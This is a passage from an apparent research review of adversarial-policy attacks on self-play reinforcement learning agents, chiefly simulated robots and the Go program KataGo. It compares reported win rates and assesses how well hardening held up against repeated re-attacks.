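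*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) added a component that imitates the opponent, and kept the pretrained parameters and settings of the earlier papers for a fair comparison. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, rewarded the adversary for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their method's average win rate was 7.3% higher than that of the best earlier method. The curiosity reward helped only when the adversary measured unfamiliarity through a model of the victim's prospects in the game.

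In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to write the adversary's reward function. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o proposed four candidates and selected the best based on how well adversaries trained on each one performed. Further training then focused on the moments when a mistake would harm the victim most.

The papers that give separate figures for You Shall Not Pass show steady progress over the method of Gleave and colleagues:

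| Study | Win rate of Gleave and colleagues' method | Win rate of the new method | What the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 86% | – | Best of five adversaries |
| Wu and colleagues | about 50% | about 60% | Average of eight |
| Guo and colleagues | 51% | 73% | Average of six |
| Jiang and colleagues | 51% | 85% | Not specified |

The oldest method won 86% of its games in its original test but only about half in every later one. Wu and colleagues attributed the gap to the random starting conditions of training, which they averaged over and Gleave and colleagues did not. If they are right, the original method is unreliable, and a typical run produces an adversary barely better than the runner's normal opponent. The later methods improve on this average, but none of their win rates exceeds what the best adversary had already achieved against the runner.

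The runner's worst known result has therefore been 86% since the first attack. Mixing best and average results in one table would make the 2025 method look no better than the first one. Listing only averages would make the runner look much safer in 2021 than it was already known to be.

### Reading a ranking of attacks

Attacks on the same frozen victims are comparable only if the other conditions also stay constant, and they have not. The adversary of Gleave and colleagues sees only the game. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the victim's reward at each step, and the attacks of Wu and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues use the victim's observations. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information. Jiang and colleagues also don't specify whose trained robots they attacked, so it is uncertain whether they used the same victims.

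The choice of victim can favour one attack over another. Guo and colleagues first trained an adversary with an existing method, played it against the available robots in each game, and chose the robot that resisted it best. This is a demanding test for a new attack considered alone, but it favours the new method in a comparison with the older one, which is likely to do badly against the chosen victim. The selection can't explain their gain in You Shall Not Pass, where only one published runner was available.

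A higher win rate may also have causes other than a better search for weaknesses. In Sumo Ants, the adversary of Guo and colleagues learned to jump off the platform. Their version of the game kept the original rule that a fall without contact is a draw, and the adversary used this rule because of the scoring. The winner received 1,000 points and the loser −1,000, while a draw gave both sides −1,000. An adversary trained to maximize only its own points therefore gains nothing by turning a loss into a draw. If it is trained to maximize its own points minus the victim's, a win is worth 2,000, a draw 0 and a loss −2,000, so it should force a draw when it can't win.

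The adversary avoided defeat in about 88% of games by jumping to force a draw, and blinding the victim made almost no difference. Guo and colleagues accurately describe this as exploiting an unfair game, since the victim could prevent the draw only by reaching the adversary before it jumped. The result therefore shows a loophole in the rules but little about how well the victim wrestles.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary trained by Jiang and colleagues may owe part of its 85% win rate to ordinary skill. The rewards that GPT-4o wrote for it encourage it to keep its body high and stay in front of the runner, as a good blocker would, whereas the original adversary won while on the floor. Jiang and colleagues showed that the victim fails more often when forced to act at random at the critical moments, but this doesn't establish how their adversary wins. Blinding the runner would help, because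 if it still lost, the adversary would probably be blocking it physically.

Researchers have long designed attacks, adjusted their settings and measured their success on the same few robots, so an attack that ranks first on these robots might not rank first on others. Gleave and colleagues, for instance, tuned their settings on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans, then reported results for both. Repeating the adversary's training reduces the influence of luck on the attacker's side but does not add victims, so eight adversaries trained against one runner still test the attack on only one victim. Researchers can check whether a ranking holds for other robots by keeping some victims aside until the design is finished.

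Researchers still use these robots. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against backdoors, takes its clean robots from the collection of Bansal and colleagues. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes an agent fail when it meets a particular trigger, so the study modifies the robots before testing them. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead attacked agents in StarCraft II and a driving simulator, using bystanders that take no direct part in the victim's task. On four StarCraft maps, the attack reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96%. The results show that more kinds of agents fail under attack, but an attack through bystanders can't be ranked directly against one by an opponent.

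These rankings don't show whether ordinary self-play produces vulnerable robots in general, but a less prominent experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer. They trained new robots for fewer rounds of self-play and then trained adversaries against them. The new robots were weaker, winning only 18% of their games on average against the well-trained victims. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary beat the weaker runner in 93% of games and the well-trained runner, which it had never practised against, in 77%. The corresponding figures were 88% and 70% in Kick and Defend, and 55% and 50% in humanoid Sumo.

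The weakness in the runner and the kicker seems not to be specific to one set of weights, since an adversary could learn to exploit it by training against a different robot. An attacker might therefore need only a robot trained in a similar way, not a copy of the exact victim. The Sumo figures support neither conclusion strongly, because an adversary that wins half its matches may be doing no better than an evenly matched wrestler would.

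## Attacks on KataGo before its adversarial training

The robot victims were state of the art in simulation, but they walked, kicked and wrestled far worse than people do. They might therefore have lost because they lacked skill, which more training could fix, rather than because of a lasting weakness in self-play. To find out, Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their victim, a Go program that self-play had made stronger than any human.

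### The strength of the victim

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of connected enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022. It had beaten the program ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The main victim, which Wang and colleagues call Latest, was the newest version of KataGo with a reliable rating. It had trained on about 57 million self-play games, none against attackers.

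Without search, Latest plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman from 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they rate it more than 600 points above the best human, a gap at which the stronger player should win about 97% of games. These estimates are indirect because they link Latest to human players through matches between programs. They assume that a program that beats a strong player will also beat anyone that player beats. The attack is an exception, but the assumption remains reasonable for opponents trying to play good Go.

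### How the attack works

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. The network's policy output gives each possible move a probability, and its value output estimates the chance of winning. On each visit, the search follows a line of play until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates. At each position x along the way, the search picks the move c with the highest value of

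V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined after move c, π(c) is the probability the network gives c, and S is the number of positions examined from a given point onwards. The first term favours moves that have worked well so far, while the second favours moves that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. α sets the balance between the two terms. After the last visit, the program chooses its move at random, with higher probabilities for the moves it examined more.

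In self-play, the search can use one network for both sides, but an adversary's network would predict the victim's replies poorly. Wang and colleagues, like Timbers and colleagues, therefore had the adversary's search sample the victim's moves from the victim's own policy output, which requires gray-box access. The formula still applies on the adversary's turns, except that V and S exclude positions where the victim is to move, unless the game ends there.

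This model is accurate for a victim that plays without search but underestimates one that searches. Another version, called recursive search, runs the victim's whole search every time the victim's turn comes up inside the adversary's search. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so Wang and colleagues used it mainly to study how much a better model of the victim would help.

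The adversary's training starts from random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have broken the gray-box assumption, and a network trained from scratch is more likely to find odd weaknesses than to become a slightly better Go player. The adversary's network is small and needs about 1/48 as much computation per position as Latest's network. The adversary uses 600 visits per move, plays complete games against the frozen victim, and learns only from its own moves.

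A beginner that loses every game to an expert learns little from the results. KataGo's training method reduces this problem because the network also learns to predict details such as which player will own each point on the board, which it can learn even from lost games. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum of increasingly difficult victims. KataGo's developers had published checkpoints, which are versions saved throughout its training, and the adversary moved on to a later checkpoint whenever its win rate passed 50%. In the longer of the two main training runs, it then faced Latest with search increasing from 2 visits to 131,072, and had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

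### The passing attack

The first adversary wins by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. It claims one corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board and scatters a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary passes too, and two passes in a row end the game.

The result then depends on how the players count the score. Human players would agree that the adversary's weak stones were doomed and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which computers can apply without such agreement. Under these rules, KataGo gets no points for empty areas that also border enemy stones, so the adversary's corner is enough to win.

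Against Latest without search, this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games, or 99.9%. Training it took about 20 V100 GPU-days. Training Latest took at least 15,881, so the adversary used 0.13% as much computation. In a sample of 250 games, Latest passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, its network predicted a win by 134 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network estimated its chance of winning these games at 98.6%, almost exactly the true figure. A neural network can therefore learn to judge such positions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that Latest had not encountered them in self-play.

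Without search, KataGo's Latest network was vulnerable even to attacks that involved no learning. A script that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against this network, though it relied on the bonus points White receives for moving second.

A little search by Latest was enough to stop the passing attack. When Latest used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. Recursive search raised it to 88%, so the adversary's poor model of the victim had caused much of the drop. But at 16 visits the adversary won only 8% of games even with recursive search, and at 32 or more it could not exploit Latest.

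Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a hand-written rule that forbids it to pass while it has legal moves outside territory that the opponent could never take. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched victim. The patched program seems slightly weaker than the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. The rule also created a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so the right choice is to pass, but the patched victim has to play and lose the stones. Another adversary learned to set up these positions, and it beat the patched victim but lost to the original. An attack on a patched program may therefore exploit the patch itself, and researchers can check for this by running the same adversary against the unpatched program.

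### The cyclic attack

FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the project, says on its web page *Pass attack* that the rule was meant to keep adversaries from getting stuck on the passing trick. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched victim, and the new adversary learned to capture a large ring of stones.

The adversary first places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. Once the ring can no longer escape, the adversary captures it and wins by a wide margin. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. Just before move 189, it could still have saved the ring with a defence that someone with only a few months'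 experience might have found.

| Victim | Visits per move | Passing adversary's win rate | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | No search | 99.9% | 100% |
| Latest | 8 | 15% (88% with recursive search) | – |
| Latest | 4,096 | – | 97.3% |
| Latest | 10 million | – | 72% |
| Latest with passing rule | No search | 0% | 100% |
| Latest with passing rule | 4,096 | – | 95.7% |

The adversary did at least as well against the unpatched program, so it was not exploiting a fault in the passing rule. The 72% result is less precise than the others because it comes from only 50 games, and it is consistent with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* notes that the victim in those games also ran 1,024 search threads. Splitting a search among so many threads tends to weaken play for a given number of visits, but the games would have taken too long otherwise.

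The cyclic adversary took far more computation to train than the passing adversary. It used about 14% as much as Latest's training but played less than 2% as many games, because its later opponents used so much search that running them took up most of the computation. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of Latest's computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits.

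David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the attack exploits the way the network counts a group's liberties. Under his hypothesis, the network passes information along connected stones. In a ring, it does not detect when it has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly and evaluates the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring mattered by changing one or two stones to break it, without changing which groups were safe or who was winning. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and changed positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring causes the misjudgement, though the underlying error may not be the one Wu proposes.

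### How much search protects KataGo

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake. To test how much a realistic amount of search helps, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and returned to the last position in each game where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten positions.

More search corrects many of KataGo's errors, but an adversary can learn to set traps that take more moves to play out. In 25 wins over a victim with 1,600 visits, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after the victim's last chance to win. In 25 wins by an adversary trained against more search, over a victim with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. When Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits, it still chose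 a losing move in each.

When a victim searches more, the adversary's falling win rate can exaggerate how much the search protects the victim. More search makes the victim stronger, but it also makes the adversary's simple model of the victim less accurate. In one test, an older cyclic adversary won every game when it used recursive search but won less often with the simple model. Some of the victim's apparent robustness had come from the adversary's errors, so a test of a searching victim has to include an adversary that takes the search into account.

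### Headline figures from successive versions

The headline win rate against KataGo without search was above 99% from the start. The rate with search changed several times, as did the attack and the victim. The AI news site Synced (2022) reported in November 2022 a win rate above 50% against KataGo with 64 visits. One workshop abstract for *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version of the paper, gives the same figure. In the version for another workshop that year, Wang, Gleave and colleagues raised it to more than 80%.

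| Version | Attack | Victim's level with search | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2022 | Passing | Near-superhuman | Over 50% |
| Later workshop abstract, 2022 | Passing | Near-superhuman | Over 80% |
| January 2023 | Cyclic | Superhuman | Over 77% |
| Conference paper, 2023 | Cyclic, with more training | Superhuman | Over 97% |

Wang and colleagues had improved the attack a great deal by January 2023. It now beat a stronger victim without relying on early passes, though its reported win rate, 77%, was slightly lower than before. By the time of the conference paper, they had trained the cyclic adversary against victims with more search, and its win rate had risen to 97%.

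The passing attack's results against KataGo with search held up less well. The first version of the paper reported that the attack won more than half its games at 64 visits. When Wang and colleagues evaluated it again with settings closer to those of ordinary matches, it could not exploit Latest at 32 visits or more. The 2022 figures for KataGo with search therefore describe an attack that a modest change in the victim's configuration defeats.

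### Other programs and human players

The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo, so its success might have depended on a weakness specific to that network. Wang and colleagues ran it unchanged against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its opponent's, which put it at a disadvantage.

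Win rates this low don't prove that either program is exploitable in the strict sense, which would require the adversary to win more than half its games. They are still remarkable, because a player that loses to novices should have no chance against Leela Zero. In FAR AI's *Human games*, Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, beats the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary by more than 250. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public on an online server, where its rank settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It modelled its human opponents as KataGo, which probably weakened its play.

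Human players gave stronger evidence that the weakness was widespread. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the cyclic attack without a computer's help. Pelrine used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest program on the server at the time, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. According to FAR AI, a top human player with that advantage would win almost every game against any opponent.

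A person cannot reproduce an exact sequence of moves tuned to one set of weights, so Pelrine's wins show that the strategy itself works. They also make the weakness more serious in practice, because someone who has learned the strategy can use it without gray-box access or computing power. But the programs all learned by methods modelled on AlphaZero, as did the victims that Timbers and colleagues attacked separately. A program built on different principles might evaluate rings correctly.

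### Disputes over the victim and the rules

The first version of the paper drew immediate criticism from Go players and machine learning researchers, much of it on Reddit. In an exchange involving Stochastic_Machine and ARGleave, critics objected to changing the rules and defeating one component on its own, then drawing conclusions about a very different system. KataGo's network is designed to guide a search, and hardly anyone plays against it without the search.

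Gleave, writing as ARGleave, called this a fair criticism and said that the team wanted to attack KataGo when it used more search. But he argued that the result for the bare network was informative because the network beats many people by itself, and that a search might need to be very large to correct a network that systematically misjudges certain positions. He was also concerned that AI researchers were tempted to assume that a large enough network with human-level average performance would also have human-level robustness.

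The critics were right about the passing attack, which revealed a weakness in the network that even a small search corrects. The cyclic attack answered their objection by beating KataGo when it used far more search than it needs to be superhuman. Gleave's prediction about systematic errors also proved correct, most clearly in the five positions that KataGo could not solve even with a billion visits.

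The dispute over scoring is harder to settle. Many Go players thought KataGo deserved to win the games it lost by passing, since it would have won them under human rules. Gleave, again posting as ARGleave, replied that the team had used the same scoring rules as KataGo's training. Another participant, KellinPelrine, whose username matches the name of the expert who later joined the project, doubted that KataGo had ever had a chance to learn the full rule, because it might have trained only on a version closer to human rules, in which players need not capture doomed stones.

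According to the later paper, KataGo trained under many different rules, and its network receives the current rules as an input. Its creator estimated that the rules used in the attack made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting rules that differ only in details irrelevant to the attack. KataGo also has optional settings that make it pass earlier, as a courtesy to human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had turned them off. KataGo therefore lost under rules that it had been configured to follow and had trained under. This makes the passing attack a real failure of that victim, but it doesn't show that KataGo misplays the game as people score it. The cyclic attack doesn't have this limitation, because capturing a huge group wins under any normal Go rules.

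### Whether self-play is training for robustness

Critics who accepted the result could still call it unsurprising. Idealized forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but practical versions are not guaranteed to do so. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, self-play can cycle through the same strategies indefinitely.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this theory but cite work suggesting that real games such as Go contain fewer of these circles as the players improve. If so, a program as strong as KataGo should lose mainly to stronger programs, but it lost to an adversary that novices can beat. The theory allows for such a weakness, but no one could have predicted from it that the weakness would take little computing power to find or be simple enough for a person to learn to exploit. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that probably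 none of the best programs is superhuman, since strong human players can beat them. Whether that is right depends on what "superhuman" means, because KataGo plays far better than any human against ordinary opponents but is much worse than an ordinary club player at defending a ring of stones.

Accounts also differ on whether anyone had tried to make KataGo robust. Gleave and colleagues had described their robot victims as trained by self-play to be robust to opponents. In the Reddit debate, a critic quoted Gleave as calling KataGo "explicitly trained to be adversarially robust". But in 2024, Tseng and colleagues, including Gleave, wrote that the Go programs had not been designed with robustness in mind.

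If self-play counts as robustness training, KataGo was a defended victim, and its defence failed even after tens of millions of games against an opponent trying to win. If self-play is only a way of becoming strong, KataGo was an undefended victim. In that case, the attack shows that great strength does not ensure robustness, but leaves open how well a program would do if trained to resist attack.

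The second reading fits KataGo's training better, so this report classes Latest as an ordinarily trained victim. A copy of KataGo is a poor opponent for exposing an error that both copies make. If both misjudge rings as safe, neither has much reason to attack one, and rings are rare in normal play anyway. The first reading has some support, since Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find and remove weaknesses that are easy to discover. KataGo's developers had also dealt with several known problems by hand, for example by giving the network the results of a separate calculation for long capturing sequences that Go programs often misread. Later versions of KataGo are a different case because, as FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* explains, Wu began to include positions from the cyclic attack in the program's training in December 2022.

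## Training a victim against a known attack, then attacking again

The obvious response to a successful attack is to train the victim on it, as David Wu did with KataGo. To test whether this works, researchers harden the victim, replay the old attack, and then attack again with an adversary trained against the hardened victim. Gleave and colleagues did all three with a simulated robot in 2019, and the Go researchers have since re-attacked three hardened KataGo networks.

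Replaying the known attack takes little compute because the adversary already exists. The victim usually does very well, but it has just trained against this same adversary. Failure would show that it learned little from that training, while success doesn't show whether it has overcome the underlying weakness or learned to stop only one way of exploiting it, as in the rock-paper-scissors example.

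A re-attack can separate these two cases, although a failed one may only mean that the attacker's training ended too soon. An adversary that continues from its old weights starts with the known attack, so it mainly tests whether the victim can withstand variations on it. An adversary trained from scratch, or from an early checkpoint, is more likely to find a new attack.

### Hardening the runner

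Gleave and colleagues hardened the runner from You Shall Not Pass in two ways. They trained one version only against the adversary that wins while lying on the floor. The other version faced either that adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game. They trained both versions with the same method and settings they had used for the adversary.

In the replay, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10% against both retrained runners. But the runner trained only against the adversary had lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. This is common in neural networks because training on a new task can overwrite what the network needs for the old one. Training against both opponents mostly prevented this. The normal blocker won 57% of games against the runner trained that way, compared with 48% against the original runner.

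Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on cues that are useful against a normal blocker but easy for an adversary to manipulate. The blinding test fits this explanation, since the blinded runner also resisted the adversary and did worse against the normal blocker. If this explanation is right, a victim may have to lose some skill against normal opponents to resist this kind of attack.

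New adversaries trained against each hardened runner won at least as often as the first adversary had won against the original runner. Like the first adversary, they lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner rather than making it fall without contact. Gleave and colleagues find this encouraging because the adversary could no longer win just by confusing the runner. They propose hardening on a larger scale, with a growing pool of opponents.

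However, the new adversaries also beat the original runner. It had probably been vulnerable to tripping all along, and the first attack had found an easier way to win. Hardening removed the weakness that the first attack exploited, but the runner's worst result was no better than before.

### KataGo's first round of hardening

Wu trained KataGo against the cyclic attack without making it play the adversary. From mid-December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Wu was unsure whether such a low rate would have any effect. Wu picked the positions by hand from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. According to FAR AI's *Beyond the Board*, the developers also added cyclic positions that online players had found. This eventually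 raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent.

The last 60-block network from before the change lost all 50 of its games against the cyclic adversary at 200 visits. By May 2023, a network of the same size won all 50 games at 32 visits and all 400 at 1,600 visits. A network that loses a few per cent of its games could still win 50 in a row, but it would be much less likely to win 400. Without search, the newer network lost 118 of 2,000 games, or 5.9%.

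Wang and colleagues also examined the activations of two smaller networks that had trained on the cyclic positions. On a ring position, these differed from Latest's activations much more than those of networks with a similar amount of ordinary training did. In one late layer, the activations that had changed most were the same ones that change when altering a single stone breaks the ring. The training had apparently affected how the networks process rings, although Wang and colleagues caution that this layer may not be the source of the problem.

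At this point the defence had 400 straight wins and a plausible explanation for its success. Wang and colleagues then trained the cyclic adversary for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days, first against an earlier hardened network and then against the one from May 2023, which used up to 2,048 visits. Afterwards the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but in the example game the ring was at the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

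A 47% win rate falls just short of proving the victim exploitable in the strict sense. It is still a clear failure of human-robustness, because KataGo lost games through a blunder that an amateur would avoid. The attack also had to change to beat the new victim, which made it weaker against the old one. The retrained adversary won 56% of its games against Latest, down from 97%.

### The gift attack

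Tseng and colleagues next attacked a KataGo network from December 2023. It had received 3.3 times as much training that included attack positions as the May network, and they estimate that it is superhuman at 64 or more visits per move. They attacked it from two starting points.

Tseng and colleagues started one adversary from the version that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days, replacing its frozen opponent with newer KataGo networks as these came out. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 visits. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original cyclic adversary had varied the shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect that hardening had left fewer ways to make the attack work.

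The other adversary started from a much earlier stage, when the original adversary could just beat Latest without search and had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It learned a different one, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack.

The attack depends on eyes, which are empty points enclosed by a group of stones. A group with two separate eyes can never be captured. The adversary first plays some stones inside KataGo's territory, where they ought to die. KataGo then needlessly adds a stone beside one of its own, and the adversary captures both. KataGo cannot immediately capture one stone back, as it normally would, because that would recreate an earlier board position, which the positional superko rule in force forbids. The adversary uses the delay to make a second eye, and its group survives.

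The researchers' web page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game that KataGo played with 512 visits. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm at that point. At move 344 the same mistake saved an adversary group at the top of the board, and KataGo repeated it on the left at move 366. KataGo lost by 10.5 points.

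The mistake is strange because KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule, but the rule makes it so damaging. This attack therefore depends on the rules in force in a way that the cyclic attack does not.

The gift adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, though it was trained with only about 6% of the computation used to train its victim. Its win rate fell sharply beyond 1,024 visits. At one stage of training, the adversary learned to prolong its games, and 59% of them reached the move limit. To stop this, Tseng and colleagues had to penalize reaching the limit more heavily than an ordinary loss. Later, they increased the victim's search from 128 to 256 visits too early, and the adversary's win rate collapsed. It recovered when they went back to 128. If they had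 given up after the collapse, the December network would have seemed vulnerable only to rings.

The gift adversary won no games against Latest, even when Latest had only 4 visits. This might mean that the weakness appeared only in recent networks, or that the adversary was too specialized to exploit it in others. Wu examined older networks and found that they misjudged the gift positions too, which favours the second explanation. Training on rings therefore probably neither created the weakness nor changed it.

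### The second round

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training. KataGo again did very well in the replays. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits dropped from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0% in 200 games.

Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against the new network for only 293 GPU-days. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped while its win rate was still rising, because games against a victim with more search had come to require too much compute.

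| KataGo network | Earlier adversary, replayed | Adversary trained for this network | Adversary's training as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest (June 2022) | – | Cyclic: 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic: 0% at 1,600 visits | Cyclic: 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| December 2023 | – | Cyclic: 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
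| December 2023 | – | Gift: 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic: 3% at 4,096 visits; gift: 0% at 512 | Cyclic: 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |

The last column shows each adversary's total training, including stages inherited from earlier adversaries. It uses Tseng and colleagues' estimates of KataGo's training, which are higher than Wang and colleagues', so the original attack is listed as 10% instead of 14%.

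Differences between the attackers may explain most of why KataGo appears easier to beat in the table in May 2024 than in December 2023, despite the extra hardening. At 65,536 visits, the adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of games against the December network, while the cyclic adversary trained against the December network won only 27%. The 27% result therefore underestimated how weak the December network was. Tseng and colleagues think that the earlier adversary had settled on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

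### The rise from 0% to 92%

Tseng and colleagues report in their introduction that further training raised the original adversary's win rate against the defended KataGo from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. This result is more dramatic than any of the cyclic re-attacks in the table, but the introduction doesn't give the number of visits for either win rate.

The computation suggests that the victim was the May 2024 network. Training the original cyclic adversary into the larger-ring version took 1,448 GPU-days, or 7.9% of the roughly 18,400 GPU-days spent training KataGo between December 2022 and May 2024. The larger-ring adversary won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits, and its win rate falls as the victim searches more, so the 92% figure probably applies to a smaller search. The 75% and 56% figures are more useful for comparisons with other attacks because their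 settings are known.

Whether the attack took less compute than the defence, as the 8% suggests, also depends on what counts as defence. Nearly all of those 18,400 GPU-days went on ordinary self-play that KataGo would have needed anyway. If 0.3% of the games started from attack positions, and these games took about as much compute as the others, training against the attack took only about 55 GPU-days. By that estimate, the attackers used many times more compute than the defender used to counter them. Tseng and colleagues likewise conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding it. The defender's difficulty is that the next attack will differ from the one it trained against.

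### What the hardening achieved

The defence made the attacker's work harder. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took much more computation against the May 2023 network than against Latest. They estimated very roughly that reaching a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days of further training. Training the original adversary to win 97% of its games against Latest took 2,223 GPU-days in total.

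That forecast now looks too favourable to the defence. It concerned a different network, but Tseng and colleagues reached 75% against the more heavily hardened May 2024 network with less than a sixth of that computation. They had also changed the training setup so that the victim's settings matched those of the evaluation games more closely, which may have helped. An attacker who already has a good adversary needs only the additional training, which in the last re-attack took less than 1% of the computation used to train KataGo.

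The hardened networks benefit more from search than Latest did. Latest still lost 82% of its games at 1 million visits, whereas the May 2024 network lost 56% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues judged this benefit against how quickly extra search helps a network beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Extra search helped KataGo more slowly against the strongest adversaries than against the copy, so by this measure it was still poor at using search to correct its mistakes.

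So far, the hardening seems to have protected KataGo quite well against a human attacker. Before it, Kellin Pelrine had beaten a customized KataGo almost every time. Pelrine later tried to copy the new attacks by hand. Against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, Pelrine failed more than 20 times with the first of the new cyclic attacks before winning, and in the winning game had to disguise the final threat to the ring as an attempt to capture other stones. The gift attack worked for Pelrine at 1 visit but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512.

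But the attack with the larger ring was much easier for a person to copy. Pelrine used it to beat the same December network on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits. So a person with no access to the network could still beat a hardened KataGo at a level of search where it is far stronger than any human. To defend against any of these cyclic attacks, KataGo only has to capture the small group inside the ring before it loses the ring.

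### Newer KataGo networks

The May 2024 network was the last and strongest of its design. That month, KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because adapting their software would have required considerable work. There appears to be no published attack on KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks. This does not show that they are safe, since all three hardened networks that researchers re-attacked were vulnerable.

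Later papers can also make the oldest result seem to describe the current program. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for example, cites the win rate of over 97% against "the leading Go-playing AI, KataGo". That win rate was against Latest, a network from June 2022 with no training on cyclic positions, playing at 4,096 visits.

### Retraining in StarCraft II

Retraining went worse for the StarCraft II agents that Peng and colleagues attacked with bystander adversaries in 2025. They froze three of the adversaries and retrained the victims with them present. The paper's text and the caption of its results table give different maps for this experiment.

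| Victims' win rate | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| With the adversaries present | 0% | 80% |
| Without them | 95% | 35% |

Peng and colleagues report that the retraining did not converge, so the victims' performance never settled. The 80% win rate may have been measured while the agents were still changing. Even so, the retrained victims had clearly learned to cope with these adversaries and had lost much of their ability to play without them, like the runner that trained only against its attacker.

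Peng and colleagues conclude that simple retraining is not an effective defence. That is fair for this experiment, but they don't describe mixing attacked games with ordinary ones, an approach that had earlier preserved most of the runner's normal skill. The results don't rule out that a mixture would have worked better here too.

They also tested two existing defences on a map with one soldier on each side, where an undefended victim won 4% of its games under attack. CAMP, a defence designed for altered observations, raised this to 6%. PATROL, which trains victims against adversarial policies in two-player zero-sum games, raised it to 82%, and the victim still won 98% when no attacker was present.

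When Peng and colleagues retrained the adversaries against the PATROL victim, the victim's win rate under attack fell from 82% to 38%. That is still more than nine times the undefended victim's rate, though they describe the fall as a collapse. They also changed the "adversarial density", which presumably means the number of attackers, so some of the fall may be due to more attackers rather than better-trained ones. Repeating the attack with the retrained adversaries in their original number would show how much of PATROL's protection remains after retraining alone.

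## Training against many attacks and changing the network

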